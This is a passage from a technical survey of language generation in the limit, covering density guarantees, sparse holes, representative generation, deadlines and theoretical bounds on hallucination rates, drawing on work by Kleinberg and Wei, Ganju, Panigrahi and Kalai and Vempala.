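The *scope* is the number of candidates above the cut-off. The scope and a counter τ both start at 1. After each new example, the algorithm checks whether its guess still fits.

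- If the guess fits and has stayed the same for the previous 2^τ steps, the algorithm adds one candidate to the scope. If this changes the guess, τ goes up by one.
- If the guess fits but hasn't yet lasted that long, the scope stays as it is.
- If the example contradicts the guess, τ goes up by one. The algorithm returns along the old chain to the last language that still fits, makes it the new guess, and shrinks the scope so that it ends there.

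After each of these checks, the generator outputs the smallest number in its guess that neither player has produced. (Early in the game there may be no suitable language to return to, and the algorithm then takes the first candidate that fits. This happens only finitely many times.)

The waiting time doubles with every change of guess. After ten changes, the generator must keep a guess for 2,048 steps before it may consider another candidate.

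Shrinking the scope doesn't make the algorithm invalid. The target never conflicts with an example, so once it is permanently critical and in the scope, the scope never shrinks enough to exclude it. The scope must eventually reach the target, because it shrinks only when an example rules out a language, and only finitely many languages come before the target. Therefore, from some point on, every guess lies inside the target.

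### Why switch losses become negligible

In the second collection, an adversary might try to exploit the patient algorithm by getting it to change its guess from L_1 to L_5, which lacks the numbers from 6 to 31. Until the guess changes, the adversary must avoid showing any of these numbers, because each would rule out L_5. But the generator, still guessing L_1, takes the smallest number available at each step, so it produces 6, 7, 8 and the rest itself. If the algorithm waits at least 26 steps, the generator produces them all before the guess changes. The adversary can then rule out L_5 by showing 6, but it gains nothing, since the generator has already produced 6.

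The general proof uses the same reasoning. Suppose the adversary shows a new number x, which forces the guess back from L_j to a larger language L_i. Before the generator first moved on from L_i, it kept that guess for 2^τ steps, where τ is the value at that time. During those steps, x was in L_i and neither player had produced it, but the generator chose other numbers, so all 2^τ of them must be smaller than x.

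We can therefore assign each switch loss to a group of smaller numbers that the generator produced earlier. Different losses have different values of τ, and their groups don't overlap. If there are w losses among the first n numbers, the groups contain at least 2 + 4 + ... + 2^w numbers, all of them below n. This sum is at least 2^w, so w can't exceed log₂ n.

So among the first million numbers of the target, the adversary can inflict at most 19 switch losses after the guess has settled inside the target. Let M be the number of strings that the adversary claims before then. The generator's total is at least the adversary's total minus M and log₂ n, and the two totals add up to n. The generator therefore covers at least

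(n − M − log₂ n) / 2

of the first n strings. M doesn't depend on n, so the share tends to at least one half.

If the generator produces q outputs per step, each ordinary claim by the adversary can be matched with q smaller outputs, which gives q/(q + 1), the same upper limit as before.

The guarantee doesn't limit how long the generator takes to reach half. M is finite, but it depends on the collection and the adversary's order, and nobody can bound it in advance. If M is ten million, the formula gives no bound for the first million strings. Lower density also doesn't depend on when the generator produces each string, so one produced after a trillion steps counts as much as one produced immediately.

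### Guesses that swing while the outputs stay dense

The patient algorithm covers half the target but never stops changing its guess. Kleinberg and Wei showed that this instability is unavoidable for some collections. They considered generators that must guess a language at each step, and required every guess from some step on to lie inside the target.

On the blocks, the staged adversary from the previous section now ends each stage j when the generator names a language inside L^j. The target is L^∞, but the adversary forces the generator to name one of these smaller languages at infinitely many steps, and they all have density zero in L^∞.

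Kleinberg and Wei also gave an algorithm that guesses the target language itself infinitely often, and guesses a language not contained in the target only finitely often. The patient algorithm does the same. Whenever its guess drops from the target to a smaller language, the adversary must eventually show a string of the target that the next smaller language in the chain lacks. That string rules out this language and everything below it, so the guess returns to the target. On the blocks, the best a generator can do is alternate forever between densities of one and zero.

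How thin the guesses must become depends on the collection. Kleinberg and Wei look for sequences of smaller languages in which each string of the target eventually appears and then stays in every later language. The languages L^1, L^2, L^3, ... form such a sequence. The guesses must keep falling to the density of the thinnest such sequence in the collection. If there is no such sequence, the guesses don't have to become thin at all.

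In one of Kleinberg and Wei's examples, the language L_k contains the numbers from 1 to k and all multiples of 100, and the target is the set of all positive whole numbers. The guesses must keep returning to a density of 1/100, but Kleinberg and Wei give a rule that keeps the outputs from being mostly multiples of 100. If the adversary shows a multiple of 100, the generator outputs the next unused multiple of 100. If the adversary shows any other number n, the generator outputs n + 1, or the next suitable number if n + 1 isn't available, although the examples shown so far don't guarantee that this output is correct.

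The generator can keep taking such gambles because the adversary has only finitely many numbers that can trigger them if the target is really L_k. In that case, the generator makes finitely many errors. If the target contains every number, the gambles are always correct, and the output density comes close to one half.

Thin periods don't permanently lower the total, because strings that neither player has produced remain available. While the adversary on the blocks shows only powers of two, the generator may produce only powers of two as well. When the adversary moves to the next block, the generator can produce its share of the numbers both players skipped.

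This recovery depends on further examples. If the examples stop while the guess is L^10 and the generator continues from that guess alone, it will produce only the rest of L^10, which is a vanishing share of L^∞. The one-half guarantee therefore applies to a generator that keeps learning, and a model that has finished training is closer to one whose examples have stopped.

### When the adversary shows only part of the target

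So far the adversary has had to show every string in the target eventually. Real training data are incomplete. In their second paper, Kleinberg and Wei let the adversary choose any infinite subset of the target and show only the strings in it. They call this *partial enumeration*.

The generator may now never be able to guess a single candidate safely. Suppose each candidate L_n contains every positive whole number except n. The target lacks some odd number, and the adversary shows only even numbers. The generator can't learn from these examples which odd number is missing, and every candidate except the target contains that number.

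The solution is to guess the overlap of several candidates. The overlap of L_1, L_2, ..., L_k contains every number above k, and all of these are correct once k is at least the missing number. Kleinberg and Wei prove that overlaps of finitely many candidates are enough for error-free generation from every countable collection, whatever infinite part of the target the adversary shows. Their algorithm can also choose these overlaps so that its guess infinitely often contains everything the adversary will ever show.

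Cai and colleagues get the same result by adding all such overlaps to the list of candidates and running the patient algorithm on the longer list. Without the overlaps, the algorithm can fail completely. In their example, L_1 contains the odd numbers and the multiples of 4, the target L_2 contains all the even numbers, and each remaining candidate contains the even numbers from some point on. The adversary shows 4, 8, 12 and so on. L_1 fits every example and contains none of the other candidates, so the algorithm never moves on from it and outputs odd numbers forever, all of which are errors. The overlap of L_1 and L_2 is the set of multiples of 4, which is safe because they are all in the target.

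If the part the adversary shows has lower density α in the target, the generator can guarantee a lower density of α/2. In the example just given, the multiples of 4 make up half the even numbers, so the guarantee is one quarter. No algorithm can guarantee more in general. If the part shown is itself one of the candidates, every example fits both that candidate and the full target. An error-free generator must then eventually stay inside the smaller language, where the adversary can limit it to half of the strings.

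This result shows one way that training data can lead to narrow output. With complete data, requiring every output to be valid doesn't reduce the share of the language that a generator can be guaranteed to cover. If the data cover only a tenth of the language, the guaranteed share falls to 5%, because the generator may have no evidence that the rest is correct. If the part shown has density zero, the generator can still avoid errors, but the theorem no longer guarantees any breadth.

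### Random choices

The adversary's strategy for taking half depends on watching the generator. Cai and colleagues also consider an adversary that must fix the entire order of its strings in advance. Randomness then helps the generator, because the adversary can't avoid wasting turns on strings the generator has already produced.

Suppose both players know the target, and the generator divides it into batches of four and puts each batch in a random order. Whenever the adversary shows a number from a batch, the generator outputs the first number in its order for that batch that neither player has produced. If the adversary shows a, b, c and d in turn, the generator answers a with b, c or d. If it chooses b, the adversary's next turn adds nothing new, and the generator can then choose c or d. Averaged over the possible orders, the generator produces 13/6 numbers per batch, or about 54% of the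 batch.

The share grows with batch size and approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The problem is equivalent to matching arriving customers to items without knowing who will come next. Karp, Vazirani and Vazirani found the best randomized method for that problem in 1990, and Cai and colleagues use it. Because the target is unknown, they combine the method with the patient rule. The generator takes each new batch from its current guess and must reserve 2^τ batches before it may consider another candidate. They also prove that no generator can guarantee an expected share above 1 − 1/e against every fixed order.

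The advantage shrinks as the generator produces more per example. With q outputs per step, the best guarantee is q/(q + 1) against an adversary that reacts and q(1 − e^(−1/q)) against one that doesn't:

| Outputs per example | Adversary reacts to the outputs | Adversary fixes its order in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 63.2% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 78.7% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 95.2% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 99.5% |

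The last column is closer to ordinary training in one respect, because text that people wrote before a model existed can't depend on the model's outputs. Both columns approach 100%, which confirms that the figure of "one half" mostly reflects how many turns the generator gets.

### Does the order of the strings decide the answer?

All these results depend on a fixed order of the strings, and a different order can turn a low density into a high one. The powers-of-two generator has density zero in L^∞ when we list the numbers by size. We could instead list one number that isn't a power of two, then two powers of two, then another non-power, then four powers of two, and so on, doubling the run of powers each time. This list still includes every positive whole number, but the same generator now has density one.

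Kleinberg and Wei recognize this sensitivity and give a similar example with even and odd numbers. They defend the measure by treating the order as a ranking of importance, so that density measures how many of the n most important strings the generator produces. This makes sense when people agree on a ranking, such as words by frequency, but different people would rank poems or research ideas differently.

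Cai and colleagues show that, for any finite number of rankings, a generator can reach a lower density of one half in all of them at once. A generator that makes random choices can raise this to 1 − 1/e against an adversary that fixes its order in advance.

The idea is easiest to see with a known, finite set of strings. The generator divides the strings into pairs, and whenever the adversary shows one member of a pair, it outputs the other. It ends up with exactly one string from each pair. If both members of a pair are among the first n strings in one of the rankings, the generator has one of the two. It can fall short of half of the first n strings only because of pairs with one member among them and the other ranked later.

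With a single ranking, the generator can pair neighbors, and a cut-off splits at most one pair. With k rankings of m strings, neighbors in one ranking may be far apart in another, but the strings can always be paired so that no cut-off in any ranking splits more than 4(m/2)^(1 − 1/k) pairs. For a million strings and two rankings, that is about 2,828 of the 500,000 pairs. The generator is then sure to cover at least 49.7% of the top 500,000 strings in either ranking. For infinite languages with an unknown target, the generator forms the pairs in batches from its current guess, again using the patient waiting rule.

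This answers only part of the objection, because the generator needs the rankings in advance and the bound weakens quickly as their number grows. With ten rankings, the bound exceeds the total number of pairs until there are more than about two million strings, so it gives no guarantee for smaller sets. The limit is still one half, but the generator may take far longer to approach it.

No generator can guarantee a positive density under every possible ranking. The adversary can always claim infinitely many strings first, and a ranking can place long enough runs of these strings between the generator's outputs to give the outputs a density of zero. "Half the language" therefore has a meaning only relative to one ranking or a finite number of them. Even then, the generator can miss a long stretch of strings far down the list with little effect on the average over the first n strings.

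## Can a generator cover half the language and still leave whole regions empty?

If we delete every number from 2^k to 2^k + k from the positive whole numbers, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, we remove 2 and 3, then 4 to 6, then 8 to 11. The gaps keep getting longer, but the distance between them grows much faster, and only 209 of the first million numbers are missing. The remaining set has lower density 1, the highest possible. Yet it lacks 1,001 numbers in a row starting at 2^1000, and longer gaps follow.

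Kleinberg and Wei use this example to motivate a stricter measure. Let a window J be a finite run of consecutive strings of the target K. The *lower Banach density* of the output O is

lim inf |O ∩ J| / |J| as |J| → ∞,

where J may start anywhere. For each length, we look for the window with the smallest share of outputs, and then see what happens to that share as the length grows. In the example there is an empty window of every length, so the lower Banach density is 0. A large window with few or no outputs is a *sparse hole*.

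With one output per example, the ceiling is still one half. If the generator knows the target is all the positive whole numbers, it can pair 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on, and respond to each example with its partner. Every pair eventually contains an output, so outputs make up about half of every long window.

A generator that always chooses the smallest available number, as the patient-scope algorithm does, fails this test even when it knows the target. The adversary can list 1,001 to 2,000 while the generator is still working through 1 to 1,000, and later repeat this with longer runs. To avoid holes, a generator has to choose numbers near the latest example.

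### Why look at regions?

Kleinberg and Wei introduce the new measure because language models represent text as points in space, not as a ranked list. An *embedding* turns a text into a fixed number of coordinates, with similar texts usually close together. If a generator produces almost nothing in a large part of that space, it may be neglecting a whole kind of text. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* gives topics, styles and combinations of attributes as examples.

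In this model, each string is a point on a grid with d coordinates, and a window is a box with a lower and an upper limit on each coordinate. Kleinberg and Wei use boxes rather than balls because whether a point falls inside a box depends only on the order of the points along each coordinate. With one coordinate, the boxes are intervals on the number line.

### How an adversary forces a hole

Kleinberg and Wei prove that for some collections of languages, every generator that eventually stops making errors must leave arbitrarily large sparse holes. Their construction places markers farther and farther apart on the number line. Each language contains an initial stretch of numbers, all the markers, and the *a* numbers after each marker, where *a* is fixed for that language, except that finitely many markers may have longer runs after them. The collection also includes the set of all numbers,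 which is the target here.

Suppose the adversary wants to claim p, p + 1, p + 2 and p + 3, where p is a distant marker. It has so far behaved as though a were 0, and it now shows p. The generator could prevent this by answering p + 1, but the examples still fit a language in which p stands alone, and in that language p + 1 would be an error.

If the generator does answer p + 1, the adversary tries again at a later marker, and between attempts it fills in the strings it has skipped. If the generator answered p + 1 at every attempt, the adversary would list a complete language with a = 0, and the generator would make infinitely many errors on it. So at some marker the generator must not answer p + 1, and the adversary takes it.

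The generator could now answer p + 2. If it did this at marker after marker, the adversary would end up listing a language with a = 1, where all those answers are errors. So at some marker the adversary gets p + 2 as well, and the same argument gives it p + 3 and eventually a run of any length. It then starts again farther out with a longer run, treating everything used so far as part of the initial stretch, so the generator's lower Banach density is zero.

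Letting a generator produce more outputs per example raises the average share of the language it can guarantee to cover, but Kleinberg and Wei show that the lower Banach density can still be zero, which means the generator misses arbitrarily long runs of consecutive strings in the language. It stays out of these runs because entering them risks errors, and extra outputs don't remove that risk.

### Collections without forced holes

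The block example doesn't force holes. Suppose the target is L^∞ and the adversary shows 70, which is in block 6. This rules out L^1 to L^5, and every remaining candidate contains all of block 6, so the generator can safely answer 71 and keep pairing numbers in that block. The adversary gains at most about one number each time it opens a new block, and a window of n numbers overlaps only about log₂ n blocks.

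The relevant difference between the two collections is their *Cantor–Bendixson rank*, which we can compute in rounds. In each round, we remove every language that has a tell-tale when compared only with the languages still present. The rank is the number of rounds needed to remove every language.

In the block example, the first round removes every L^j and leaves only L^∞, the one language without a tell-tale. With no smaller languages left in the collection, L^∞ now has a tell-tale, so the second round removes it and the rank is two. A collection that satisfies Angluin's condition has rank one.

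Higher ranks come from nested uncertainty. One example places a copy of the block collection on the even numbers and another on the odd numbers, with one language for each combination of a member of the first copy and a member of the second. The first round removes the combinations of two sparse languages, the second removes those with one sparse and one full part, and the third removes the combination of two full parts. In the marker collection, the rounds remove the languages with a = 0 first, then those with a = 1, and so on, so no finite number of rounds removes them all.

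Kleinberg and Wei prove that a generator can guarantee a lower Banach density of one half for every collection of finite rank. The rank depends only on which strings each language contains, not on their order. So some generator can reach one half under any ordering of the strings, though different orderings may require different generators.

### The exact optimum on a line

Finite rank is sufficient but not necessary for one half, and it leaves open what happens between one half and zero. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* settles this for the number line.

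Consider a chain of candidates K = L₀ ⊃ L₁ ⊃ ... ⊃ L_r, each strictly inside the one before. It divides K into layers: the strings in L₀ but not L₁, those in L₁ but not L₂, and so on down to L_r itself. The adversary starts in the smallest language and opens the layers one at a time. It gets the first string of each layer, and after that the players can alternate. If a layer D has m strings in the window, the generator is therefore sure of at most m/2 of them, rounded down. Adding these up gives the *pairing score* of the window J:

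p(J) = (1/|J|) Σ ⌊|D ∩ J| / 2⌋ = 1/2 − (number of layers with an odd count in J) / (2|J|).

The score depends less on the length of the chain than on how the strings in the window are distributed among its layers. A window of 100 strings scores zero if each string comes from a different layer, as happens with the markers, and one half if it contains two strings from each of 50 layers.

The adversary can't use just any chain. At each step down, it needs a smaller language that contains every example shown so far. A tree T records its options: wherever the tree continues, any finite set of examples from the current language must fit in one of the next languages. Every path down the tree must end. For a path H, let c_n(H) be the lowest pairing score, in the limit, on distant windows of at least n strings. Then

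b_n(K) = inf over T of sup over paths H in T of c_n(H),

and the optimum b(K) is the limit of b_n(K) as n grows. The adversary chooses the tree, but the examples and the generator's responses determine which path the game follows, so the formula takes the path with the highest score.

*Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* proves that no error-free generator can guarantee more than b(K), and that a single generator achieves b(K) for every target in the collection. Each numbered result in the paper also has a formal proof in Lean.

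The earlier result about rank follows because, if K disappears in round s, every tree has a path with at most s layers, so b_n(K) is at least 1/2 − s/(2n). For L^∞ on the blocks, s is 2, which gives at least 0.49 for n = 100. The bound depends only on when K disappears, so it holds even if other languages never do. In the marker collection, a generator can therefore reach one half on every language except the set of all numbers, where it gets zero.

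Every value between zero and one half is the optimum for some target. The optimum is one quarter, for example, when a copy of the marker collection is placed on the even numbers and all the odd numbers are added to every language. The odd numbers are then always safe, and the generator can secure half of them, which is a quarter of any long window. It can't guarantee more because the adversary can still claim long runs of even numbers. Replacing the odd numbers with a denser or sparser shared set gives the other values.

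### Holes in two dimensions

With two or more coordinates, holes can appear even when the generator knows the target. Kleinberg and Wei rely on a theorem by Chen, Pach, Szegedy and Tardos. For any number c, there is a finite set of points in the plane such that, however we color them with two colors, some upright rectangle contains at least c of the points, and all the points in it are the same color.

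Each point's color shows which player claimed it. The single-color rectangle might belong to the generator, so the target includes two copies of the set, far apart. When the generator takes a point in one copy, the adversary takes the matching point in the other. The two copies end up with opposite colors, so the adversary has claimed every point of a rectangle in at least one of them. If the target contains such pairs for larger and larger c, the adversary can force a lower Banach density of zero, even when there is no uncertainty about the language.

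These rectangles can be enormous but contain very few points of the target. *Filtered* lower Banach density excludes them by using only rectangles in which the number of target points becomes arbitrarily large compared with a threshold based on the rectangle's volume V (the number of grid positions in it). *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* lowers the threshold to log^(1+τ)(2 + V) for any τ above zero. For a square with sides of a million, V is 10^12, and with τ = 0.1 the threshold is only about 39 points.

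With this filter, one generator can guarantee any chosen share below one half for every target of finite rank. It can't always guarantee exactly one half, even if the target is the full grid and the generator is told this. The filter also doesn't remove holes caused by uncertainty about the target. If the marker collection lies along one axis of the grid, the filtered density can still be zero.

### Trade-offs between targets

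On a line, one generator can be the best for every target. In two dimensions, a generator may have to do worse on one target to do better on another. The example in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* has a full grid, extending forever upward and to the right, and vertical strips of limited width that extend upward forever. (The strips also have finite additions at the bottom, and some have regularly spaced gaps, which the proof uses to keep the generator out of distant areas.)

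The adversary divides the grid into cells of two by two points and first takes the lower-left point of a cell. If the generator answers with the lower-right point, which improves coverage along the row, the adversary takes the upper-left point. If the generator answers with the upper-left point, which improves coverage along the column, the adversary takes the lower-right point. Each cell therefore gives the generator at most one useful output.

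In a block n cells wide and m cells high, the horizontal tests contain 2nm points in total, and so do the vertical tests. At most nm outputs count toward the two kinds of test combined, and no output counts toward both kinds. The average horizontal share and the average vertical share therefore add up to at most one half.

Only tall windows can grow without limit on a strip, so vertical coverage matters there, while wide windows also matter on the full grid. Any finite set of examples fits both the grid and some strip, so waiting for more examples never settles which one is the target. If a generator guarantees a share x on the grid and y on every strip, then x + y ≤ 1/2.

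Considered separately, the best guarantees are 1/4 on the grid and 1/2 on the strips. But a generator that achieves 1/4 on the grid can guarantee at most 1/4 across the strips, and one that achieves 1/2 on every strip can guarantee nothing on the grid. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* compares this to developers balancing conflicting preferences among a model's users. The comparison is loose, because the conflict here comes from two players competing for the same points, whereas a deployed model can write about one subject without losing the chance to write about another.

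### Are boxes a good stand-in for topics?

Boxes are a rough substitute for topics or styles. Rotating an embedding leaves every distance between texts unchanged but changes which texts fit together in a box. A topic may form a tilted or curved cluster, and any box that contains it may also contain unrelated texts. The definition also allows very long, thin boxes, which needn't correspond to any recognizable subject.

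The infinite grid is another idealization. Kleinberg and Wei justify it partly on the grounds that computers store embeddings with limited precision. But a fixed number of limited-precision coordinates allows only finitely many different points, so many strings in an infinite language would have to share the same point. The theorems instead assume that each string has its own point, and they apply to boxes containing more and more strings. They don't determine whether a model will neglect a particular topic of fixed size.

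A larger problem is that a hole in the marker construction is different from a gap in a language model's output. The hole is a run of numbers that the adversary used up before the generator could safely enter it. When a language model rarely writes in some style, its training data haven't exhausted everything that could be written in that style. The forced holes still show that caution can keep a generator out of an area until nothing new is left to generate there. Kleinberg and Wei present the link to real models as a question for further work.

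### Asking for the right proportions

If particular topics matter, we can name them directly instead of looking for them among boxes. *Representative Language Generation* (Peale, Raman and Reingold, 2025) starts with a list of groups, such as pictures of cats, dogs and rabbits. At each step the generator produces a probability distribution over outputs. For every group, the probability of producing a member must be within a tolerance α of that group's share of the distinct examples seen so far. If a third of those examples are cats, the probability of producing a cat must be within α of one third.

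The generator must meet this requirement from the first step, but it only has to stop making errors eventually. The difference is reasonable because a generator can check its proportions against the examples but can't check whether its outputs are correct.

With finitely many groups, this is possible for every countable collection of languages, including the marker collection. Peale and colleagues adapt Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm to skip any candidate whose unseen strings can't give the right proportions, since the last critical candidate might contain only cats. Sparse holes are harder to avoid because lower Banach density depends on an unlimited number of regions, while the groups here are a finite list fixed in advance.

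Infinitely many groups can make the task impossible, even with one known language. Let the language be all the positive whole numbers, and let each block from the block example be a group. If the adversary counts upward, then by 127 it has shown all 64 numbers in block 6, just over half of its examples so far. If the tolerance is one half or less, the generator must give block 6 some probability, but the block has no unseen numbers left. The same thing happens at the end of every block, so the generator fails infinitely often. For larger tolerances, groups that grow faster have the same effect.

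Peale and colleagues show that the task is still possible with infinitely many groups under an extra condition. For groups that don't overlap, the condition requires that the groups with only finitely many members in the target contain finitely many strings in total. The blocks violate this condition because every block is finite and together they contain every number.

Representative generation limits one kind of concentration that density doesn't measure. A generator could make a thousand cat pictures for every picture of another animal and still eventually produce every animal picture. The proportional requirement rules this out if the examples are evenly mixed, but it doesn't require variety within a group. A generator that chooses among one new cat, one new dog and one new rabbit, each with probability 1/3, meets the requirement perfectly. A generator may also omit any group whose share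 of the examples is below the tolerance, and it must reproduce any imbalance in the examples.

Representative generation is also harder to compute than ordinary generation. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator can work by checking, finitely many times at each step, whether a given string belongs to a given language. Peale and colleagues prove that no generator limited to such checks, even with similar checks for groups, can achieve representative generation for all finite collections of languages and groups. Checking strings one by one can show that a language contains another unseen cat, but never that none are left.

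## How many errors does broad coverage cost?

The one-half guarantee for error-free generators sets no limit on how late a string may appear. Ganju and colleagues added deadlines and showed that, for some collections, an error-free generator produces almost none of the language on time, however generous the deadlines are. A generator that keeps making errors, but more and more rarely, can still produce half.

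### Adding deadlines

Ganju and colleagues rank the strings as Kleinberg and Wei do, and treat the ranking as an order of preference. High-ranked strings might be shorter programs or simpler proofs, which a good generator should find first. The string at rank i in the target counts only if the generator outputs it by step D(i), where D is a deadline function. If D(i) = i^1.5, the 100th string is due by step 1,000 and the 10,000th by step 1,000,000.

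*Timely density* is lower density with the late strings left out, so the earlier results correspond to having no deadline at all.

### Why error-free generators are too late

With the block collection, the adversary can defeat every generator that eventually stops making errors. It works in stages, as before. In stage j, it completes block j and then shows only powers of two, as if the target were L^j.

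If L^j were the target, the generator would make only finitely many errors, so it must eventually stop producing numbers outside L^j if the adversary continues in this way. The adversary keeps going until so many deadlines have passed that the generator's outputs outside L^j are a negligible share of the numbers due. Its outputs inside L^j are also a negligible share, because L^j contains a vanishing share of all numbers. Nearly every number due by this point is therefore missing from the generator's output.

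The adversary then completes block j + 1 and repeats the process, each time waiting until the share is even smaller. It eventually completes every block, so the target is L^∞, and the timely density is zero.

Suppose the deadline is i^1.5 and the adversary is in stage 10. By step one billion, the first million numbers are due. L^10 contains only 2,056 of them. If the generator has produced 500 numbers outside L^10, it has produced at most 2,556 of the million, or about 0.26%.

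The generator can still generate the skipped numbers once the adversary moves on, but they no longer count. Later deadlines don't help either, because the adversary knows D and can wait longer. Even if the number at rank i isn't due until step 2^i, enough numbers eventually come due.

### The minimum error rate

The same argument gives a lower bound on how often a generator must make errors. The hallucination rate at step t is the expected share of the first t outputs that are errors. Let D⁻¹(t) be the first rank whose deadline is at step t or later, which is roughly the number of strings due by step t.

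To produce a fixed share of those strings on time, the generator needs a number of outputs proportional to D⁻¹(t). On the blocks, nearly all of these must lie outside the sparse language L^j that the adversary is imitating. If the target turns out to be L^j, they are all errors. The generator can't tell the two cases apart by step t, so it must risk a number of errors proportional to D⁻¹(t). Dividing by the number of steps gives a rate of

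D⁻¹(t) / t.

Ganju and colleagues prove that if a generator's hallucination rate shrinks faster than this, its timely density is zero. The result also covers generators that make random choices.

With a deadline of i^1.5, D⁻¹(t) is t^(2/3), so the bound scales as t^(−1/3). At a million steps, 10,000 strings are due, which gives a rate of about 1%. At a billion steps, the rate is 0.1%. These numbers only show the bound's scale. The bound leaves out constant factors and applies only as t grows without limit, so it doesn't imply that any particular generator will have a 1% error rate at step one million.

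Looser deadlines require fewer errors. For a deadline of i^2, the same calculation gives an error rate of 0.1% at a million steps, and for the much tighter i^1.1 it gives 28%.

With linear deadlines such as D(i) = 10i, by contrast, D⁻¹(t)/t stays at about one tenth. Any error rate that tends to zero eventually falls far below this, so the timely density is zero. To meet linear deadlines on the blocks, a generator would have to risk errors at a rate that does not tend to zero.

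### Mixing in rare gambles

For every deadline that grows faster than linearly, Ganju and colleagues give an algorithm with a timely density of one half, the most that any generator can guarantee. Its hallucination rate tends to zero and can stay only slightly above the lower bound. The algorithm takes most of its outputs from Kleinberg and Wei's error-free generator, which covers half the language when there are no deadlines, and occasionally outputs a string that may be wrong.

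The algorithm divides time into epochs, with epoch m ending at step D(m). In each epoch it considers the first C(m) candidate languages on the list, where C grows without limit but very slowly. At each step, it gambles with probability

10 · C(m) / (D(m) − D(m−1)),

or with certainty if this is more than one. To gamble, it picks one of the C(m) candidates at random and outputs the highest-ranked string in it that neither player has produced. At all other steps it outputs whatever the error-free generator would have chosen.

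Each epoch then contains about 10 · C(m) gambles. Once the target is among the candidates, about ten of these gambles use the target. By step D(i), the algorithm has very probably made at least i gambles on the target, and each one took the highest-ranked string still available. So by that step, the two players have together produced all of the first i strings.

The generator must also get its half of the strings. Suppose the adversary and the error-free generator, playing without gambles, would need more than D(i) steps to cover the first i strings. Then by step D(i) the adversary has taken at most about half of those strings, and the generator has gotten the rest by gambling. If they would need D(i) steps or fewer, the error-free generator gets about half on its own. Gambles replace some of its outputs, but too few to change its share in the long run.

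This shows only that half of the first i strings appear by step D(i), but each string must meet its own, earlier deadline. Ganju and colleagues solve this by running the algorithm with slightly tighter deadlines than the real ones, so that only a vanishing share of strings can be late.

The gambles become rare slowly. With a deadline of i^1.5 and C held at five candidates for simplicity, the epoch that ends at step one million lasts about 150 steps. About 50 of its outputs, or a third, are gambles, although some of those will be correct. The epoch that ends at step one trillion lasts about 15,000 steps, and its 50 gambles are 0.3% of the outputs. With a deadline of 10i, every epoch would last ten steps, so the gambles could never become rare.

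The guarantee also takes effect only after the target joins the list of candidates. Tighter deadlines force C to grow more slowly, so a target far down the list joins later. Ganju and colleagues conjecture that deadlines of about i^1.618, where the exponent is the golden ratio, best balance these two delays.

### Error-free generators can be on time now and then

The impossibility result concerns lower density. Upper density reflects only a generator's best periods, but Ganju and colleagues found that an error-free generator can reach a timely upper density of one half, even when the string at rank i is due by step i.

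The generator uses Kleinberg and Wei's guessing rule, which keeps returning to the target. Whenever the guess changes to a larger language, the generator adds that language to a queue. It works through the queue one language at a time, outputting the highest-ranked string that is still on time. It moves to the next language only when its timely share of the current one is close to one half, and the share must get closer each time. If the guess never stops changing, the target appears in the queue again and again.

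Suppose the generator starts on the target at step 1,000. The first 1,000 strings are already late, and the adversary may have taken up to 1,000 others, so at least 98,000 of the first 100,000 strings remain. The generator can get half of these on time, or 49% of the total. But it then moves on to other languages in the queue, and the share of the target's strings that it has gotten on time may fall almost to zero before it returns. On the blocks, the adversary can keep making this happen.

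### Do errors always buy coverage?

*Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* sets no deadlines but also allows errors, even infinitely many, as long as their share of the output tends to zero. A generator that makes errors only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on meets this condition, with 20 errors in the first million steps.

Such errors improve the guarantee only when the adversary permanently withholds a large part of the target. An error-free generator may then have to stay within the part shown. By occasionally risking an error, a generator can explore the rest, and it can do so slowly because the adversary will never show those strings. If the adversary shows almost nothing, allowing errors raises the guaranteed coverage from nearly zero to nearly one. With complete data, the guarantee is one half with or without errors.

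Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, studied uncountable collections of languages, which are too large to put on a numbered list, even an infinite one. An error-free generator can already cover half of any language in a countable collection, so they looked for uncountable collections where generation is possible only if the generator may make errors. They set no deadlines and measured the long-run share of steps at which the generator makes an error.

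One of their collections uses a tree in which every node has two children. A node at depth d holds d strings, and each language consists of all the strings along one endless path from the top. Once the adversary shows a string from a node, the node's other strings are safe to output. But when the adversary shows the last of them, the generator has to guess which child comes next, and the adversary can choose the other one. This causes one error per level, so no generator ever stops making errors. But each level has one more string than the last, so the error rate tends to zero. After 1,000 levels, the generator has made 1,000 errors in 500,500 steps, or about 0.2%.

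Panigrahi and colleagues also show that for any error rate above zero, up to 100%, some collection requires exactly that rate. The collection of all infinite sets of positive whole numbers requires a 100% error rate, because an adversary can prevent the generator from ever producing a correct new number.

Making more errors doesn't always increase coverage. Suppose the collection contains every set of positive whole numbers that includes all the powers of two. A generator that outputs only powers of two never makes an error, but its density can be zero. A generator that also guesses other numbers does no better against an adversary that alternates between showing a power of two and showing the smallest other number that neither player has produced. The target is the set of numbers the adversary shows, so if the generator guesses a number that isn't a power of two and hasn't been shown yet,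 that guess is an error. The generator's correct new outputs are therefore all powers of two, which have density zero in the target.

This works because the collection contains every set the adversary might end up with, so the adversary can effectively choose the target as it goes. Most of those sets have no finite description, so they are a poor model of a human language or a body of facts. In a countable collection, each bet on the target eventually succeeds because the target has a fixed place on the list. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the one by Ganju and colleagues. Panigrahi and colleagues leave open whether errors can ever raise density in their own setting.

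### Facts that appear once in training

A separate line of work derives an error rate from statistics, without an adversary. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider a model that learns from n independently sampled documents, each containing at most one fact. The facts are all true, and they are arbitrary, meaning that the model can't infer one from the others. Their example is who ate what for lunch, where, when and why.

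A model is calibrated if its probabilities match real frequencies. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days. Similarly, when a calibrated generator gives a certain probability to each of a set of statements, those statements have that probability, on average, in the language it learned from.

The *monofact rate* is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by n. It is close to the probability that the next document will contain a fact missing from the training data, a classic result called the Good–Turing estimate. If the monofact rate is 20%, about a fifth of new documents will contain unfamiliar facts. A calibrated model has to give roughly that much probability to unfamiliar statements. But it has no basis for favoring the true ones, and false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all the unfamiliar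 statements it generates are false.

In its simplest form, the bound holds for at least 99% of training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 · (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n.

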